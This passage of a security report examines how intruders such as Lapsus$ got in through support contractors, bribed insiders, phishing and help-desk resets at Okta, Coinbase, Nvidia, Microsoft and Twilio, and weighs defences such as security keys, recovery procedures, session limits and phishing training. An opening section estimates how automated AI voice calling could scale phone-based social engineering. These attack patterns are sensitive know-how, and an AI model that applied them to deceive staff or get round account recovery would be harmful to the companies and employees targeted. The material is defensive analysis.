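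Voice cloning, which imitates a particular person, adds little for callers who pose as IT. An employee at a large company doesn't know what the IT staff sound like, so any confident voice will do. Cloning is more useful to callers who pose as employees when someone knows the employee's or manager's voice. For example, a help desk that asks an employee's manager to confirm a reset may rely on recognising the manager, and cloning threatens that check, which is one of the better ones. The Dutch police got their 120 tips by broadcasting a caller's real voice, and an artificial voice of any kind would protect callers from this.

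The biggest change would come from making many calls at once. A human caller can talk to only one person at a time, and the Teams campaign shows how much time he spends on people who hang up or don't answer. Calling people in turn also gives the company time to react, as with login prompts. If 2 percent of employees who answer do as the caller asks, a tenth of the others report the call, and the first report stops the attack, the same calculation gives a human caller working one call at a time about a 17 percent chance of success.

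If software instead calls 100 employees in the same five minutes, the reports come too late. The chance that at least one employee complies is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. Software half as persuasive as the human would still succeed 63 percent of the time. The 2 percent figure is invented, and real companies don't always react to the first report, as Odido's second call shows. But the comparison holds over a wide range of figures, because the human's main disadvantage is that the company has time to react between his calls. A company could partly offset the software's speed by automatically freezing new second factors when several employees report calls at once.

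Saving money on callers is a weaker reason for an established group to switch to AI. If a group spends $20,000 on callers for each $750,000 payment from a victim, the callers cost it less than 3 percent of its income. Replacing people who are good at the job would also be a risk.

The calculation is different for criminals who have no such people. Whittaker concedes that AI may make hacking easier for some would-be hackers, and it could also change whom they call. A firm that would pay at most $20,000 is hardly worth a week of a skilled caller's time, but it may be worth a week of automated calls. Small technology firms and contractors, which have so far had some protection because they are poor targets, would then get the calls that large companies get now, usually with no security team to report them to.

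## Contractors, paid insiders and the search for source code: Lapsus$ at Okta, Nvidia and Microsoft

A contractor with little worth stealing can be a target because its staff may have access to the systems of much richer clients. In January 2022 an intruder used a support contractor's computer to view the accounts of two Okta customers, and Lapsus$ later posted screenshots from that computer. The group also offered to pay employees for access, so it did not always have to deceive anyone.

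### Why outsourced support firms attract intruders

When a software company outsources customer support, the support firm's agents need a tool that can open almost any customer's account, because any customer might write in. Other agents in the same office may do similar work for a dozen other clients. An intruder who gets into the firm's network can therefore choose which client to attack, and may find the tools needed already open on an agent's screen.

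The Cyber Safety Review Board calls such suppliers an "attractive consolidation point" for intruders. The FBI told the Board that since 2019 it had seen a wide variety of groups attack suppliers to reach their clients.

The client usually doesn't manage the contractor's computers. Some companies the Board spoke to had left contractors out of their security planning, even though the contractors had sensitive access to their systems. Most contracts did not make clear who had to prevent or respond to an intrusion. After the attacks, clients that kept their contractor found it hard to verify that its security was good enough.

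The client also relies on the supplier to report a breach. In a 2022 survey by the Ponemon Institute, which the Board cites, only 34 percent of respondents believed that their suppliers would do so. The survey measured confidence, and suppliers may report breaches more often than their clients expect. Okta's supplier did report its breach to Okta in 2022, but slowly.

### Okta: from the contractor to the customers

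In early 2022 some of Okta's customer support engineers were contractors from Sykes, which the outsourcing company Sitel had acquired in September 2021. A forensic firm that Sitel hired concluded that an intruder had access to Sitel's network from 16 to 21 January 2022. In its main accounts of the incident, Okta does not explain how the intruder first got in.

Okta (2022) dates its first alert to 23:18 UTC on 20 January. Someone in an unfamiliar location had added a password to a Sitel engineer's Okta account as a new way to log in. The intruder couldn't get in because the engineer did not approve the login. Okta's security team escalated the alert after 28 minutes, and its service desk suspended the account 42 minutes after that.

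The intruder could also control the engineer's workstation remotely. That computer was already logged in to Okta, so he needed neither a password nor a second factor. If he had needed to log in as the engineer, the attack would have failed. Okta compared the remote access to a stranger sitting down at a computer that someone had walked away from in a coffee shop. Because Sitel owned and managed the machine, Okta could monitor the account but could not see who was using the keyboard.

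The intruder then reached Okta's customers through SuperUser, the internal tool in which support engineers do most of their work. Despite its name, the tool did not let engineers create or delete users or download customer databases, according to Okta's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the January 2022 Compromise* (2022). Engineers could start a reset of a user's password or second factor, but could not choose the new password. To exploit a reset, an intruder would also have needed access to the user's email account.

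That last safeguard was weaker against Lapsus$ than it sounds. Microsoft (2022) reported that the group sometimes took over employees' personal accounts and used them to complete account recovery. This weakness made no difference here, because the intruder failed to reset anything.

### From 366 customers to two

Lapsus$ posted its screenshots at 03:30 UTC on 22 March, two months after the intrusion. Okta connected the screenshots to the Sitel incident within 90 minutes and then had to work out which customers to warn. It analysed more than 125,000 log entries and counted every customer whose account any Sitel employee had opened in SuperUser during the five days. The total was 366, including customers whose accounts Sitel's engineers had opened only to provide routine support.

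In April, Okta (2022) published the conclusions of a second forensic firm, which it had hired itself:

| | Estimate in March | Finding in April |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Five days, 16 to 21 January | 25 consecutive minutes on 21 January |
| Activity counted | Everything Sitel's staff did in SuperUser | The intruder's use of one workstation |
| Customers affected | At most 366, about 2.5 percent of the total | Two |

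The intruder also saw limited information in other applications, such as Okta's internal chat, but did not manage to change any customer's settings or impersonate a customer's users.

Okta had presented its first figure of 366 customers as a maximum, so the later fall to two does not make it a mistake. A company that can't yet separate an intruder's activity from an engineer's is right to warn everyone who may be affected. The final figure comes from a firm that Okta paid, but Okta gave the customers on the original list the full forensic report and their own logs, so those customers had the means and a motive to challenge the figure.

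The dates also show how little Okta could see. The intruder controlled the workstation for 25 minutes on 21 January, which was after the first alert if Okta used UTC in both accounts. In that case, Okta was already responding, or about to respond, to an attack on the engineer's account when the intruder used the engineer's computer.

The late disclosure is harder to defend. Customers learned about the intrusion from Lapsus$, which posted screenshots of it. Forbes ran the story under a headline about "fury" that Okta had not told them for months. Sitel's investigators finished their work on 28 February and dated their report 10 March. A week later, Sitel sent Okta a summary that left out the screenshots. Okta received the full report about nine hours after Lapsus$ posted them.

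Okta admitted that it had "made an error" and was ultimately responsible for its supplier. It said that in January it had known only about a failed attempt to take over one account, and that it should have pressed Sitel harder for information. This is a partial defence, since a company like Okta can't warn customers about every login it blocks. But Okta knew that Sitel had called in forensic investigators, and it waited eight weeks for their findings. The small final number does not excuse the delay, because Okta did not know it during those weeks.

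Okta ended its contract with Sitel. It also decided to manage every contractor device that can reach its support tools itself, which addresses the blind spot of January 2022. Other changes limited what support engineers could view and let customers see when someone had used the support tools on their accounts. In October 2023, a different intruder attacked the support operation and stole session tokens from files that customers had sent to it.

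### Employees who sell access

Lapsus$ advertised for accomplices on the messaging service Telegram, where it had tens of thousands of followers and held polls on whom to attack next. The group wanted employees of its targets, or of their suppliers and business partners. According to Microsoft, an accomplice had to hand over a password and approve the login prompt, or install software that let the group control a work computer.

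Microsoft found cases in which the group had got in through people it had recruited, but did not say how many.

Advertising in public has an advantage over approaching employees one at a time. Any employee the group approaches might report it, while people who answer an advertisement have already shown interest. The group also needs to find only one seller. If one person in 1,000 would sell access, a company with 20,000 employees and contractors has about 20 potential sellers.

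Most of the checks in the earlier cases confirm who somebody is, so a willing insider can pass them as himself. Number matching fails because the intruder can read him the number over the phone and he can type it in. He would pass a video call with the help desk, and his manager would confirm that he works there. Even a security key doesn't help if he touches it himself and then lets somebody else use the session.

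If an insider does the copying on his own work computer, the login will come from the usual device and place. The company then has to rely on limiting what he can open and noticing when he opens more than his job requires. Microsoft compared the necessary defences to programmes for catching disloyal employees, but warned that a company facing Lapsus$ had much less time to react.

### The bribed agents in the Coinbase breach

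In May 2025 Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had bribed support agents overseas to copy customer records. Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) said that the agents had exposed no passwords, private keys or funds. The criminals used the data to pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to send them cryptocurrency, much as other callers pose as a company's IT department.

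The breach affected 69,461 people, according to the State of Maine's *Data Breach Notifications* (2025), which classifies it as "insider wrongdoing". Coinbase's early estimate was that it would cost between $180 million and $400 million, or roughly $2,600 to $5,800 for each person affected. The company had promised to reimburse customers who fell for the scams.

The criminals demanded $20 million in bitcoin to keep the theft quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests and convictions. The eventual cost may be 9 to 20 times the ransom, but paying probably would not have prevented most of it, because the scammers already had the data.

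*Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) traced the theft to a service centre in Indore, India, run by the Texas outsourcing company TaskUs. A source familiar with wages there said workers earned $500 to $700 a month. Another source said the criminals had also targeted other outsourcing firms, sometimes successfully. A man who claimed to be one of the hackers told the reporters that the group belonged to the Com. He said his team had bribed the agents and passed the data to others who specialised in deceiving customers. Two security researchers who had spoken to him found him credible, and one found no evidence that his statements were false.

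*Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes unproven allegations in a lawsuit against TaskUs. The suit claims that the criminals paid agents $200 for each picture of a customer's account, and that one agent took up to 200 pictures on some days and had data on more than 10,000 customers on her phone.

At $200, a single picture would have earned an agent 29 to 40 percent of a month's wages. Taking 200 pictures in one day would have earned $40,000, or about five to seven years' wages. That seems more than the criminals needed to offer, so the price or the number of paid pictures may be exaggerated, though even a tenth of the price would have been a serious temptation.

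The two sides also disagree about how many people took part. The lawsuit, citing a former employee, describes a conspiracy that included team leaders and managers. TaskUs says it found only two employees who stole data, and that the criminals had also targeted Coinbase's own staff. TaskUs laid off 226 people in Indore in January 2025. The plaintiffs say it did so because it could not identify everyone involved. A theft by two people doesn't explain the layoffs well, but the layoffs don't prove the plaintiffs' explanation.

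Accounts also differ on when the theft began and when Coinbase found out. The lawsuit dates the first thefts to September 2024, while Coinbase's notice to Maine gives 26 December. The Maine notice dates the discovery to 11 May 2025, the day the ransom demand arrived, but Coinbase's letter to customers, *Notice of Data Breach*, says the company's own monitoring detected the agents. *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt* (Paganini, 2025) adds that Coinbase had noticed improper access in earlier months and dismissed those responsible. Perhaps it had treated them as separate cases of misconduct until the ransom demand showed they were part of one campaign.

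Photographing a screen evades software that detects downloads, but the agent still has to open each record. At 200 records a day per agent, copying 69,461 would take about 347 working days, divided among the accomplices. If the support tool had let agents open only 20 records a day beyond their assigned cases, the same theft would have taken almost 3,500 days. The criminals would have needed far more accomplices or far more time, and either would have made discovery more likely. Even with the limit, they could still have stolen a smaller number of records belonging to carefully chosen, wealthy customers.

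### What intruders do after login

A support contractor or junior employee rarely has access to everything an intruder wants, so after first logging in, the intruder usually has to search for more. Microsoft saw Lapsus$ list a company's users and groups to find the most privileged accounts, then search shared documents, bug reports, code repositories and chat for credentials to those accounts.

Companies make this easier by documenting how their systems work. New engineers need instructions for connecting from home, and an intruder with an engineer's login can read them too. The Board found that one organisation had stored its procedure for accessing source code in a shared library. The earlier examples of passwords in a spreadsheet and keys in chat messages come from press reports on the Okta breach.

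The habit has outlasted Lapsus$. The FBI and CISA report that Scattered Spider looks for instructions on remote access and for documents about where a company stores its credentials. Microsoft (2026) reports that a group called Storm-2949 searched victims' cloud files for much the same material in 2026, and thinks the group was looking for a way from a cloud account into the company's internal network. Companies need such instructions, but they can keep passwords and keys out of them.

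If the search fails, the intruder can ask employees instead. The Board heard of intruders who used a company's internal chat to pose as employees, including help-desk staff and administrators. A request from a colleague's real account is more persuasive than a call from outside because it shows the colleague's name and perhaps a history of earlier conversations. Lapsus$ also called help desks at this stage to get accounts with more privileges reset. Microsoft says the callers could answer recovery questions such as the account holder's mother's maiden name.

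Source code was one of Lapsus$'s preferred targets. An extortionist can use it to threaten a technology company, and it may contain further credentials. The Board's examples include 190 gigabytes of code that press reports link to Samsung, and 70 gigabytes from the IT company Globant that came with administrators' passwords. Scattered Spider also copies code, and it looks for a victim's Snowflake account, where it can run thousands of queries at once to take large amounts of data quickly.

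Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider both listened in on their victims' responses to the intrusions. The FBI and CISA say that Scattered Spider searches email and chat for signs that the victim has noticed, and often joins the calls where staff discuss how to remove it. It sometimes creates new user accounts to keep its access, and backs them with fake social media profiles in case someone looks up the names.

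Microsoft saw Lapsus$ delete a victim's systems, which set off the crisis response, and then join the crisis calls. The Board described one case in which the group took over a shared screen and deleted resources while the victim watched. An intruder on such a call learns which accounts the company is about to close and can move to others first. Companies that had already set up a way to communicate outside the systems under attack avoided this problem.

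### Nvidia and Microsoft

The public record on the Nvidia intrusion of February 2022 consists largely of what Lapsus$ said and released. The Board does not name Nvidia in its text, but press reports cited in its notes do. Lapsus$ claimed to have taken one terabyte of data and released about 150 gigabytes. The release supports the claim of a large theft but does not confirm the full terabyte. According to one report the Board cites, the group exposed data on 71,000 employees.

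The stolen data also included two code-signing certificates. A software maker uses such a certificate and its secret key to mark a program as its own, and computers are more likely to run a program that carries the mark. Criminals later used Nvidia's certificates to sign malware, which put computers at risk even at companies that had no dealings with Lapsus$. Nvidia could not undo this by changing employees' passwords, because the certificates worked outside its own systems.

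Lapsus$ made an unusual demand of Nvidia, which had limited the use of some of its products for mining cryptocurrency. The group threatened to publish confidential data unless the company released an update that removed the limit. Nvidia could not have complied in secret, as it might have by paying a ransom, because the update would have changed products its customers owned. Complying would also have shown other extortionists that threats could influence Nvidia's engineering decisions. When the demand failed, the group offered to sell a way around the limit for $1 million plus a share of the proceeds. The Board could not establish whether anyone bought it.

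In March the group announced it had taken source code from Microsoft. It released about 37 gigabytes, covering more than 250 projects. Microsoft confirmed the group had compromised one account with limited access, and said the activity it had seen involved no customer code or data. It did not confirm or dispute the size of the theft.

Microsoft was already investigating the account when Lapsus$ boasted about the intrusion. The boast prompted the company to act faster, and it interrupted the intruders. A group that wanted attention may still have thought the boast worthwhile.

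Microsoft also said that it does not rely on keeping its code secret, and that reading the code does not increase the risk. Not relying on secrecy is sound policy, because a system that is safe only while nobody can read its code will not stay safe for long. But the claim about risk is too confident as a general rule. In the same account, Microsoft describes Lapsus$ searching code repositories for credentials, so a company can rely on that claim only if its own repositories contain no credentials.

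The table separates the group's claims from what the companies and the Board have reported:

| Company | What Lapsus$ claimed or released | What others reported | How it got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta | Screenshots of support tools | Okta: 25 minutes of control and two customers | A Sitel workstation; the route into Sitel is not explained |
| Nvidia | One terabyte claimed, about 150 gigabytes released | Board: the data included two certificates later used to sign malware | Not stated in the Board's review |
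| Microsoft | About 37 gigabytes of source code | Microsoft: one account with limited access | Microsoft says only that the group used its known methods |

The lack of detail about how Lapsus$ got into Nvidia and Microsoft matters to anyone choosing defences. A bought password, a bribed employee and a tired employee approving a login prompt would all look like one compromised account, but they call for different remedies. It would be wrong to count either breach as evidence for any one of these routes.

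### Attacks that failed

Lapsus$ did not always succeed. At Okta, the engineer refused to approve a login, which kept the intruder out of the account, although the intruder found another way to the data. Executives at one technology company ignored the group's extortion emails and heard nothing more. One company said employee training helped it spot suspicious logins, because staff across the business reported them.

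The Board found that the most resilient targets had several layers of defence. They used strong forms of MFA and could change them quickly, watched their networks for unusual account activity, and kept software up to date. Many followed an approach called zero trust, in which systems check each request instead of trusting everyone already inside the network. They had also written and practised a plan for responding to an intrusion, and trained employees to recognise one.

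Preparation mattered partly because a hurried response can itself cause damage. Some companies needed to shut systems down to stop the intruders but did not know which ones they could safely turn off. The intruders deleted one company's detection software, and the company later installed a second copy elsewhere. Companies that already knew their local FBI office or their counterparts at other firms could identify the attackers sooner. One victim used such a contact to pass on information that led to an arrest.

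This resilience did not come from spending alone. The Board agreed with several of its witnesses that expensive, novel products can't replace basic security. It also criticised organisations that saved money without considering the risk, for example by letting staff work on their own computers or outsourcing sensitive work to support firms.

The evidence for these findings is suggestive, because the Board did not compare a sample of attacked companies or count how many companies with each defence escaped harm. It also relied heavily on victims' descriptions of their own performance. Companies with practised response plans tend to have better security staff too, so it is hard to tell how much the plans themselves helped. Training also has limits. The Board praises a campaign that taught almost 100,000 employees and contractors at Cisco to recognise attacks, but an intruder still stole authentication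 data from the company in 2022.

### The prosecutions

City of London Police charged two teenagers in April 2022, a week after the first seven arrests. In September they arrested a 17-year-old from Oxfordshire, and in October Brazilian police arrested a man they suspected of belonging to the group. The FBI told the Board that it had last seen Lapsus$ active in September 2022 and thought the group had probably gone quiet because of the arrests. The Board found the timing "noteworthy" but could not rule out that members had joined other groups or changed their name.

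At least one person, Thalha Jubair, reappeared in a later case. When he attacked Transport for London, he was already serving a youth rehabilitation order, a community sentence with supervision, reportedly for offences connected to Lapsus$.

The Board had warned in 2023 that light penalties might not deter young offenders from trying again. Jubair's case fits that warning, but two other hackers carried out their attacks before a court could sentence them for earlier alleged offences. Arion Kurtaj, the Uber hacker now held in hospital indefinitely, and Owen Flowers, Jubair's partner in the London attack, were both on bail for other hacking offences at the time.

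## Which controls stop these attacks, and where they fail

Some of the hackers in these cases attacked new targets while on bail, so companies can't rely on the police to stop them. The strongest control is a login that employees can't give away, even to a caller they trust. But it protects only the login, and several of the intruders described so far never had to log in as their victims.

### How a security key defeats a relayed login

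Temoshok and colleagues call a login method phishing-resistant if it prevents an impostor site from getting its secrets "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant" (the person logging in). Typed codes never qualify, because nothing ties them to the session the person is trying to open.

Security keys and passkeys usually follow a standard called FIDO2. When an engineer registers a key with her company's login service, the key generates two linked numbers for that site alone. The private number stays on the key. The service stores the public one, which it can use to check signatures made with the private number but not to create them. A thief who copies the service's records therefore can't use them to log in.

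Each later login takes five steps:

1. The service sends her browser a challenge, a long random number that it uses only once.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the key, along with the address of the site she is actually visiting. The browser takes the address from its own connection, so a fake page cannot change it.
3. The key looks for a private number that belongs to that address, and the engineer touches the key to approve the login.
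4. The key signs the challenge and the address together.
5. The service checks that the signature matches her public number, the challenge it has just sent and its own address.

If a caller directs an engineer to a copy of the login page, the copy can relay a genuine challenge from the real site to her browser. But the browser gives her security key the address of the copy, and the key has no credential for that address, so it signs nothing. If a faulty key signed anyway, the signature would contain the wrong address and the real site would reject it. An old signature would also fail, because each login uses a new challenge. The engineer also has no code to read out to the caller.

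This protection relies on the site's address being genuine. Temoshok and colleagues consider another method, channel binding, more secure because the signature covers the particular encrypted connection. Channel binding, which US government smart cards use, works even if an intruder has obtained a certificate in the real site's name. Obtaining such a certificate is much harder than registering a lookalike address, and none of the intruders described so far needed one.

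A passkey works the same way but is usually stored on a phone or laptop. Some passkeys synchronise between a person's devices, so losing a phone is less of a problem. But synchronising also lets the private number leave the device, so Temoshok and colleagues exclude these passkeys from their top level. Okta's 2023 breach, in which a work password had synchronised to an employee's personal Google profile, suggests that companies should care where passkeys are copied.

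An employee can also use a passkey on her phone to log in on a laptop, typically by scanning a code on the laptop's screen. The standard also requires the two devices to be near each other, within 240 metres if they use Bluetooth. An intruder in another city who sends her a code would fail this proximity check.

### Twilio and Cloudflare in 2022

In July 2022 attackers sent text messages to employees of Cloudflare and of Twilio, whose software other businesses use to send texts and make calls. Employees at both companies gave up their passwords, but the attackers got into only Twilio's systems.

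At least 76 Cloudflare employees received the message within a minute on 20 July, according to Cloudflare (2022). It linked to a copy of the company's Okta login page, at an address the intruders had registered less than 40 minutes earlier. Cloudflare's system for spotting addresses that used its name had not yet detected this one because it was too new. The page sent the intruders whatever an employee typed and then asked for a one-time code.

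Three Cloudflare employees entered their passwords on a phishing page. The attackers tried to log in with them but failed because every Cloudflare application required a security key. The page would also have downloaded a remote-access program for anyone who got past the code prompt, but nobody did.

Employees began reporting the message almost immediately. The security team blocked the address on company devices within about three minutes and reset the three employees' passwords within 50 minutes. An intruder with a valid one-time code could still have logged in first, because that takes only seconds. Cloudflare didn't reprimand the three employees, since it wants staff to report their mistakes.

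At Twilio, the intruders used employees' credentials to reach internal administrative tools. Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) says the intrusion affected 209 of more than 270,000 customers, and 93 users of Authy, the company's app for generating login codes. Twilio discovered the intrusion on 4 August and last saw unauthorised activity on 9 August. It also concluded that the same people had probably obtained an employee's credentials by telephone in June.

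The intruders registered extra devices on the 93 Authy accounts, presumably to generate the victims' codes. Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine* adds that Twilio carried some of the text-message codes Okta sent for its customers, so a company that relied on those codes could have been exposed through a supplier it had never dealt with. Okta switched to another provider after the breach.

The comparison between Cloudflare and Twilio comes close to a natural experiment, because the intruders used much the same message against both companies in the same month. But the companies differed in other ways, and Twilio does not state which second factor its employees were using. Cloudflare's own logs are better evidence. They show login attempts that had the correct password but failed at the security key, so the keys stopped intruders who had already deceived employees. Twilio later gave FIDO2 keys to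 all its staff.

Cloudflare said in August 2022 that it had seen no successful phishing attack since introducing security keys. It sells some of the security products it praises in its account, but it bought the keys from another manufacturer. In November 2023 an intruder reached Cloudflare's wiki and source code using credentials that the company had failed to replace after the Okta breach and that worked without a key.

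### The easiest route in

A key protects an account only if the service refuses anything weaker. Many login pages offer another method for people without their key. A relay can select that method on the real site and show the employee a request for a code, and she may assume that her key isn't working. Temoshok and colleagues allow such alternatives at their middle level, but they say federal agencies must require a phishing-resistant login for their own staff, contractors and partners.

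Intruders can also steal an employee's session token after she has logged in or, as in the Salesforce campaign of 2025, persuade her to authorise an application. Temoshok and colleagues say services must not treat an application's token alone as evidence that she is present, because it can stay valid long after she has gone home.

Account recovery can undo this protection. Under the standard, an account at the top level usually follows the recovery rules for the middle level. The user can provide two recovery codes obtained by different methods, provide one code plus a remaining login method, or repeat the original identity check. As written, the second option seems to allow a password and a six-digit code sent by text. An intruder who has stolen the password and taken over the phone number through a SIM swap could provide both, even if the owner normally logs in with a hardware key. Only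 users who went through the strictest identity check, which is done in person, must be compared again with a fingerprint, face or similar record taken during that check.

An account is therefore only as safe as the easiest way into it. Suppose an intruder has a 20 percent chance of success with a relayed login, 10 percent with a call to the help desk and 5 percent with a stolen session token. If the three are independent and the intruder can try them all, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 32 percent. Security keys that block every relayed login reduce it to 14.5 percent. Further improvements to the login cannot lower it, but a better recovery procedure that cuts the help-desk figure to 1 percent would reduce it to about 6 percent.

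These figures are invented, but the order of priorities doesn't depend on them much. A company that has just issued security keys should review its help desk next, because attackers are likely to try calling it.

### A recovery procedure for a convincing caller

The FBI and CISA recommend phishing-resistant logins against Scattered Spider, but their advisory sets out no procedure for checking someone who calls the help desk. The cases suggest five steps:

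1. The agent hangs up and calls the employee back on a number already in the staff record, so a faked caller number doesn't help an impostor. Numbers that someone changed in the past few weeks should not count.
2. The agent sees the employee in person or by video and compares her face with the photograph on file. This can catch an intruder who has taken over her phone number.
3. The agent finds her manager in the company directory and asks for confirmation through a separate channel. The manager speaks to her before answering. An intruder who has bought her personal details now has to deceive somebody who knows her.
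4. The company notifies the employee at every address on file and waits before the new login works fully. If she didn't ask for the reset, she has time to stop it.
5. Front-line agents cannot reset administrators at all. A small internal team handles those requests, preferably in person, because one mistake could expose every account in the company.

A notice is of little use without the wait, because the employee needs time to see it. If she has a 30 percent chance of seeing it in any given hour, the chance that she still hasn't seen it is 70 percent after one hour and about 6 percent after eight. She is much less likely to see it overnight, so the company should count only her working hours. During the wait, she could have access to her calendar and chat, but not to source code or customer records.

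Temoshok and colleagues require services to support at least two notification addresses and to explain in each notice how to object. After someone recovers a top-level account, the service must also send a letter by post. The letter may take days, but an intruder who controls the account holder's email can't delete it.

#### Cloned voices, lost phones and remote staff

A cloned voice is of little use against this procedure as long as nobody accepts a familiar voice as proof of identity. The manager is the weak point, because an intruder could call her first, in the employee's voice, and tell her to expect a message from the help desk. She should therefore contact the employee herself, on a number or chat account she already uses. Temoshok and colleagues prohibit the use of voice-comparison software for logging in.

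Video is better than voice, but it isn't conclusive. Temoshok and colleagues point out that anyone can get a picture of a person's face, and they require face-recognition systems to test for fakes. A help-desk agent on an ordinary video call may have no such test, so the video could be fake. A video call should support the callback and the manager's confirmation, not replace them.

The callback fails if the employee has lost her phone, since a thief may answer it. The best remedy is a backup she set up earlier, such as a second key kept at home or a printed recovery code. Temoshok and colleagues advise services to encourage all users to keep at least two ways of logging in. An employee who loses one key can then log in with the other and register a replacement, without having to prove her identity to anyone.

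Remote staff can't easily visit an office, so the company can post a new key to the home address on file or ask an employee who lives nearby to meet them. The standard also lets the company post recovery codes, which can stay valid for up to 21 days when sent within the mainland United States. Waiting for the post is too slow for most staff, but it may be reasonable for an administrator who has lost every way of signing in and has colleagues to cover for her.

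Outsourced agents pose a different problem, because a client can't watch them follow its procedure. Clorox alleges that Cognizant's agents skipped the checks. The reset software should therefore block a reset until the manager has replied and the waiting period has passed. One of the client's own employees can also approve each request the agent collects, so that an agent who is in a hurry or has taken a bribe can't complete a reset alone.

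#### The cost to honest employees

Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, and each needs account recovery once every two years. If the checks for each recovery take 20 minutes of the employee's time and 10 of the manager's, they take 2,500 hours a year, more than one full-time job. A four-hour wait for each recovery adds 20,000 hours a year in which employees can do only part of their work.

Second keys would reduce the hours spent on both checks and waits. If four in five of these employees could log in with a spare, the checks would take 500 hours and the waits 4,000. The company would have to buy and track the extra keys, but it would also receive 4,000 fewer calls a year among which an impostor's call could go unnoticed.

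Employees who are travelling, have no private place for a video call or have a manager on leave may lose a day's work to these checks. Companies need a deputy for each manager and an alternative to the face check. Without these, help desk agents will make their own exceptions, which an intruder can also request.

### Controls after login

Device-bound sessions tie a session token to one computer. When an employee logs in, her browser creates a private key and can store it in protected hardware on her laptop. The service periodically checks that the browser still has the key. An intruder who copies the token to another computer can't pass this check, so the copied token soon stops working.

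Temoshok and colleagues described the specification as "emerging" in July 2025, and it helps only where both the service and the browser support it. It also doesn't stop an intruder who already controls the employee's computer. The person who controlled the Sitel engineer's workstation in 2022 could have continued as before, because every request would have come from the expected machine.

Shorter sessions limit how long a stolen token stays useful. The standard sets or recommends these limits:

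| Level of login | Longest session | Longest period of inactivity |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 30 days | No limit required |
| Middle | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Top | 12 hours | 15 minutes |

Shortening sessions from 24 hours to 12 cuts the average time left on a token stolen at a random moment from 12 hours to six, which is still ample time to copy files. At BeyondTrust in 2023, the intruder tried to use a stolen token within half an hour. Very short sessions can also backfire, because constant logins lead employees to look for workarounds and get used to approving requests without thinking.

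Under single sign-on, the identity provider and each application keep separate sessions, and closing one does not necessarily close the others. A security team that discovers an intruder therefore has to change the password and end the intruder's sessions in every application.

Limits on network location stopped attackers from using Okta's stolen Drift token, but they are less reliable for employees than for programs. The FBI and CISA report that Scattered Spider consistently uses proxy networks, which make a connection appear to come from somewhere else. After the 2022 attack, Cloudflare decided to refuse logins from unknown private networks and from proxies that run through home internet connections. Temoshok and colleagues allow services to use location as a warning sign, but not as proof of identity.

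A better test is whether the login comes from a company laptop. The company can put a certificate and a private key in each machine, and the standard accepts these as physical proof of identity if the login method is secure enough. An intruder who has talked the help desk into registering his phone would then also need a company laptop. This control fails if the same call can get him one, or get his own computer approved.

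The FBI and CISA also advise companies to block any remote-access program they haven't approved, including versions that run without installation. This would obstruct callers who ask employees for control of their computers, and the final stage of the attack on Cloudflare.

Alerts about new second factors can expose an intruder who has already gained access. Temoshok and colleagues require services to record when someone adds a login method, and recommend recording the device or internet address the request came from. They also require services to notify the account holder through a channel that wasn't used to make the change. Email alone is a poor choice because UNC6671 deletes warnings from mailboxes it controls. The security team should also get the alert, because an employee who has just spoken to someone posing as IT may think the new device is legitimate.

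### What training achieves

Many companies send employees simulated phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a trial on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The hospital randomly assigned the employees to five groups, and they received about one simulated email a month for eight months in 2023. After clicking, four groups saw different kinds of lesson and the fifth saw only an error page.

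The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, while almost 31 percent clicked on one about holiday policy. By the end of the study, 56 percent of employees had clicked at least once. There was no significant link between how recently employees had taken the hospital's compulsory annual training and how often they clicked.

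Training reduced the likelihood of a click by 9.5 percent in relative terms. Suppose an intruder texts 76 employees, as at Cloudflare, and each has a 2 percent chance of falling for it. The intruder would have about a 78 percent chance of deceiving at least one. If training reduced each employee's chance by the same proportion, the intruder would still have a 75 percent chance.

The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the lessons. More than half of the visits to the lesson page ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of the lessons. Those who had finished an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to fail later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Among employees who saw static pages, the odds of failing rose by about 18 percent with each lesson they completed.

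The trial covered one organisation, and it measured clicks without checking whether people would have entered a password. The untrained group may also have learned something from the error page. Ho and colleagues still conclude that technical controls, including hardware-based MFA, probably offer better value.

#### Replies and other studies

In SC Media's *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, Roger Grimes of the training company KnowBe4 acknowledged his bias but argued that such studies never run training as his company recommends, with simulated phishing at least once a month. UC San Diego Health sent its simulated phishing emails about once a month, so his objection about frequency is weak here. Its annual training, which showed no measurable benefit, used KnowBe4's material.

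Grimes also pointed to his company's much larger dataset. KnowBe4 (2025) reports that the share of employees likely to fall for phishing dropped from 33.1 percent to 4.1 percent after a year of training. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effects of easier test emails or of staff learning to recognise the tests. Click rates varied so widely between emails at UC San Diego Health that a change of emails alone could produce a drop of that size.

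Beauceron Security's *Why Bad Awareness Training Fails*, another vendor's reply, argues that the trial shows only that badly delivered training fails. This objection is fairer, and Ho and colleagues accept that a very different kind of training might do better, but their trial tested the kind that many companies buy.

Other studies mostly point the same way:

- Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm and found no significant effect on clicking or reporting. Only 462 of them were untrained. With click rates of around 10 percent, that gives a margin of error of almost 3 points, so the study could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one at UC San Diego Health.
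- Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, offered a voluntary lesson to half of their participants after a click. In the group with the lesson, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the group without it.
- Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed records of 19,341 university employees from 2016 to 2020. They estimate that clicking on a test and seeing its lesson raised the chance of clicking on the next by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, perhaps because the first click had no bad consequences. Lessons that explained how to report an email, or how it played on emotions, largely removed the effect.
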